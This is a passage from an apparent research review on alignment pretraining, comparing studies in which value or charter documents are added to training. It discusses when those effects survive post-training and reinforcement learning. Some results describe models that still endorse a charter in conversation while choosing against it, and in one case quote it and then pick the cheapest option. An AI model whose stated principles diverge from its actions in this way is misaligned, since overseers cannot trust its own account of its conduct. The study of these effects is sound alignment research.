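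The evidence conflicts on when to insert the documents. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit from late insertion. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) added short first-person reflections on values to about 10% of pretraining documents, either from the start or only at the end, with the same reflections and later post-training in both cases. On unfamiliar moral dilemmas, the 3-billion-parameter model with early reflections did 19 points better than the one with late reflections, which did no better than a model with none. The advantage was only about 4 points in a smaller model with less pretraining. But late insertion was enough to make the models resist attempts to get around their safety training.

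These results may be compatible, because the documents in *Alignment Pretraining* resembled its test questions, whereas Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were less like anything in the reflections. Late training might be enough for situations that resemble the training data, while less similar ones might need longer exposure. If so, OpenAI's case would be the hardest, because it added its data late and tested on situations far from that data.

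The most important difference seems to be the training that follows. Li and colleagues followed the documents with chats that demonstrated the same principles, while OpenAI's reasoning training included nothing similar. Even a small amount of contrary data can reverse the effect. In another test with the charter, Baines and colleagues fine-tuned GLM-4.5-Air on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter and price later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. When 164 of the examples were replaced with ones that favored price over the charter, that figure fell to 13%. The odds of following the charter fell by a factor of about 60, which is a compounded drop of about 2.5% per contrary example. In conversation, the model still endorsed the charter about as often as before.

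Unrelated data can also weaken the effect. Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that a small set of documents raised Llama 3.1 8B's score on a test of compassion toward animals to 77%, compared with 40% for chat examples, though the documents supplied about 27 times as many training tokens. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 examples of ordinary instruction training. The models in *Alignment Pretraining* kept their advantage through millions of conversations, perhaps because they had seen far more documents.

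### What this implies for the pretraining prior

Tice and colleagues found that a large difference between base models mostly survived post-training that wasn't aimed at it. This supports a weaker version of the claim that the prior governs behavior in contexts that post-training doesn't cover. The same post-training also affected different models unevenly, which is evidence against the literal version of the claim, that post-training changes nothing in those contexts.

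OpenAI's agentic result is harder to interpret than it looks. A prior assigns probabilities separately in each context, so documents that change a model's answers about fictional AIs may leave its probabilities almost unchanged in a coding task. If that happened, the lack of an effect says little about whether the prior matters in coding tasks. The finding that further reinforcement learning mattered more is stronger evidence against the claim, because that training rewarded no safe conduct and still changed behavior in contexts it didn't cover. (Rewarding good conduct in health conversations also changed behavior elsewhere, as the previous section described.)

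Model spec midtraining suggests that the prior can influence what a model learns from demonstrations. In the main comparison on the email test, documents and demonstrations together worked better than either alone. The prior's influence may matter most when demonstrations are few, since Qwen3-32B did as well without the documents once it had enough demonstrations. The persona selection model would predict this, because a few demonstrations could elicit a character that the documents had already described.

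Reinforcement learning can also change which of two behaviors a model prefers when it rewards both equally. Baines and colleagues trained a Gemma 4 model on crew assignments in which following the charter and choosing the lowest price always earned the same reward. After SFT on these cases, the charter documents raised compliance by 34 points. After reinforcement learning without written reasoning, they raised it by only 8, and all the models came to slightly favor the lowest price. This resembles Barzdukas and colleagues' finding that reinforcement learning amplifies whichever of two equally rewarded policies the model initially favored. When the model reasoned in writing first, reinforcement learning reduced the documents' effect only slightly, though the model sometimes quoted the charter and then chose the cheapest crew.

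A better test would combine the designs. Researchers could train a base model on documents that explain a spec, add the demonstrations, and then run long reinforcement learning on maths and code without any safety training. Testing the model with tools before and after that last stage would show whether the reinforcement learning erased the documents' effect, which OpenAI's experiment could not establish.
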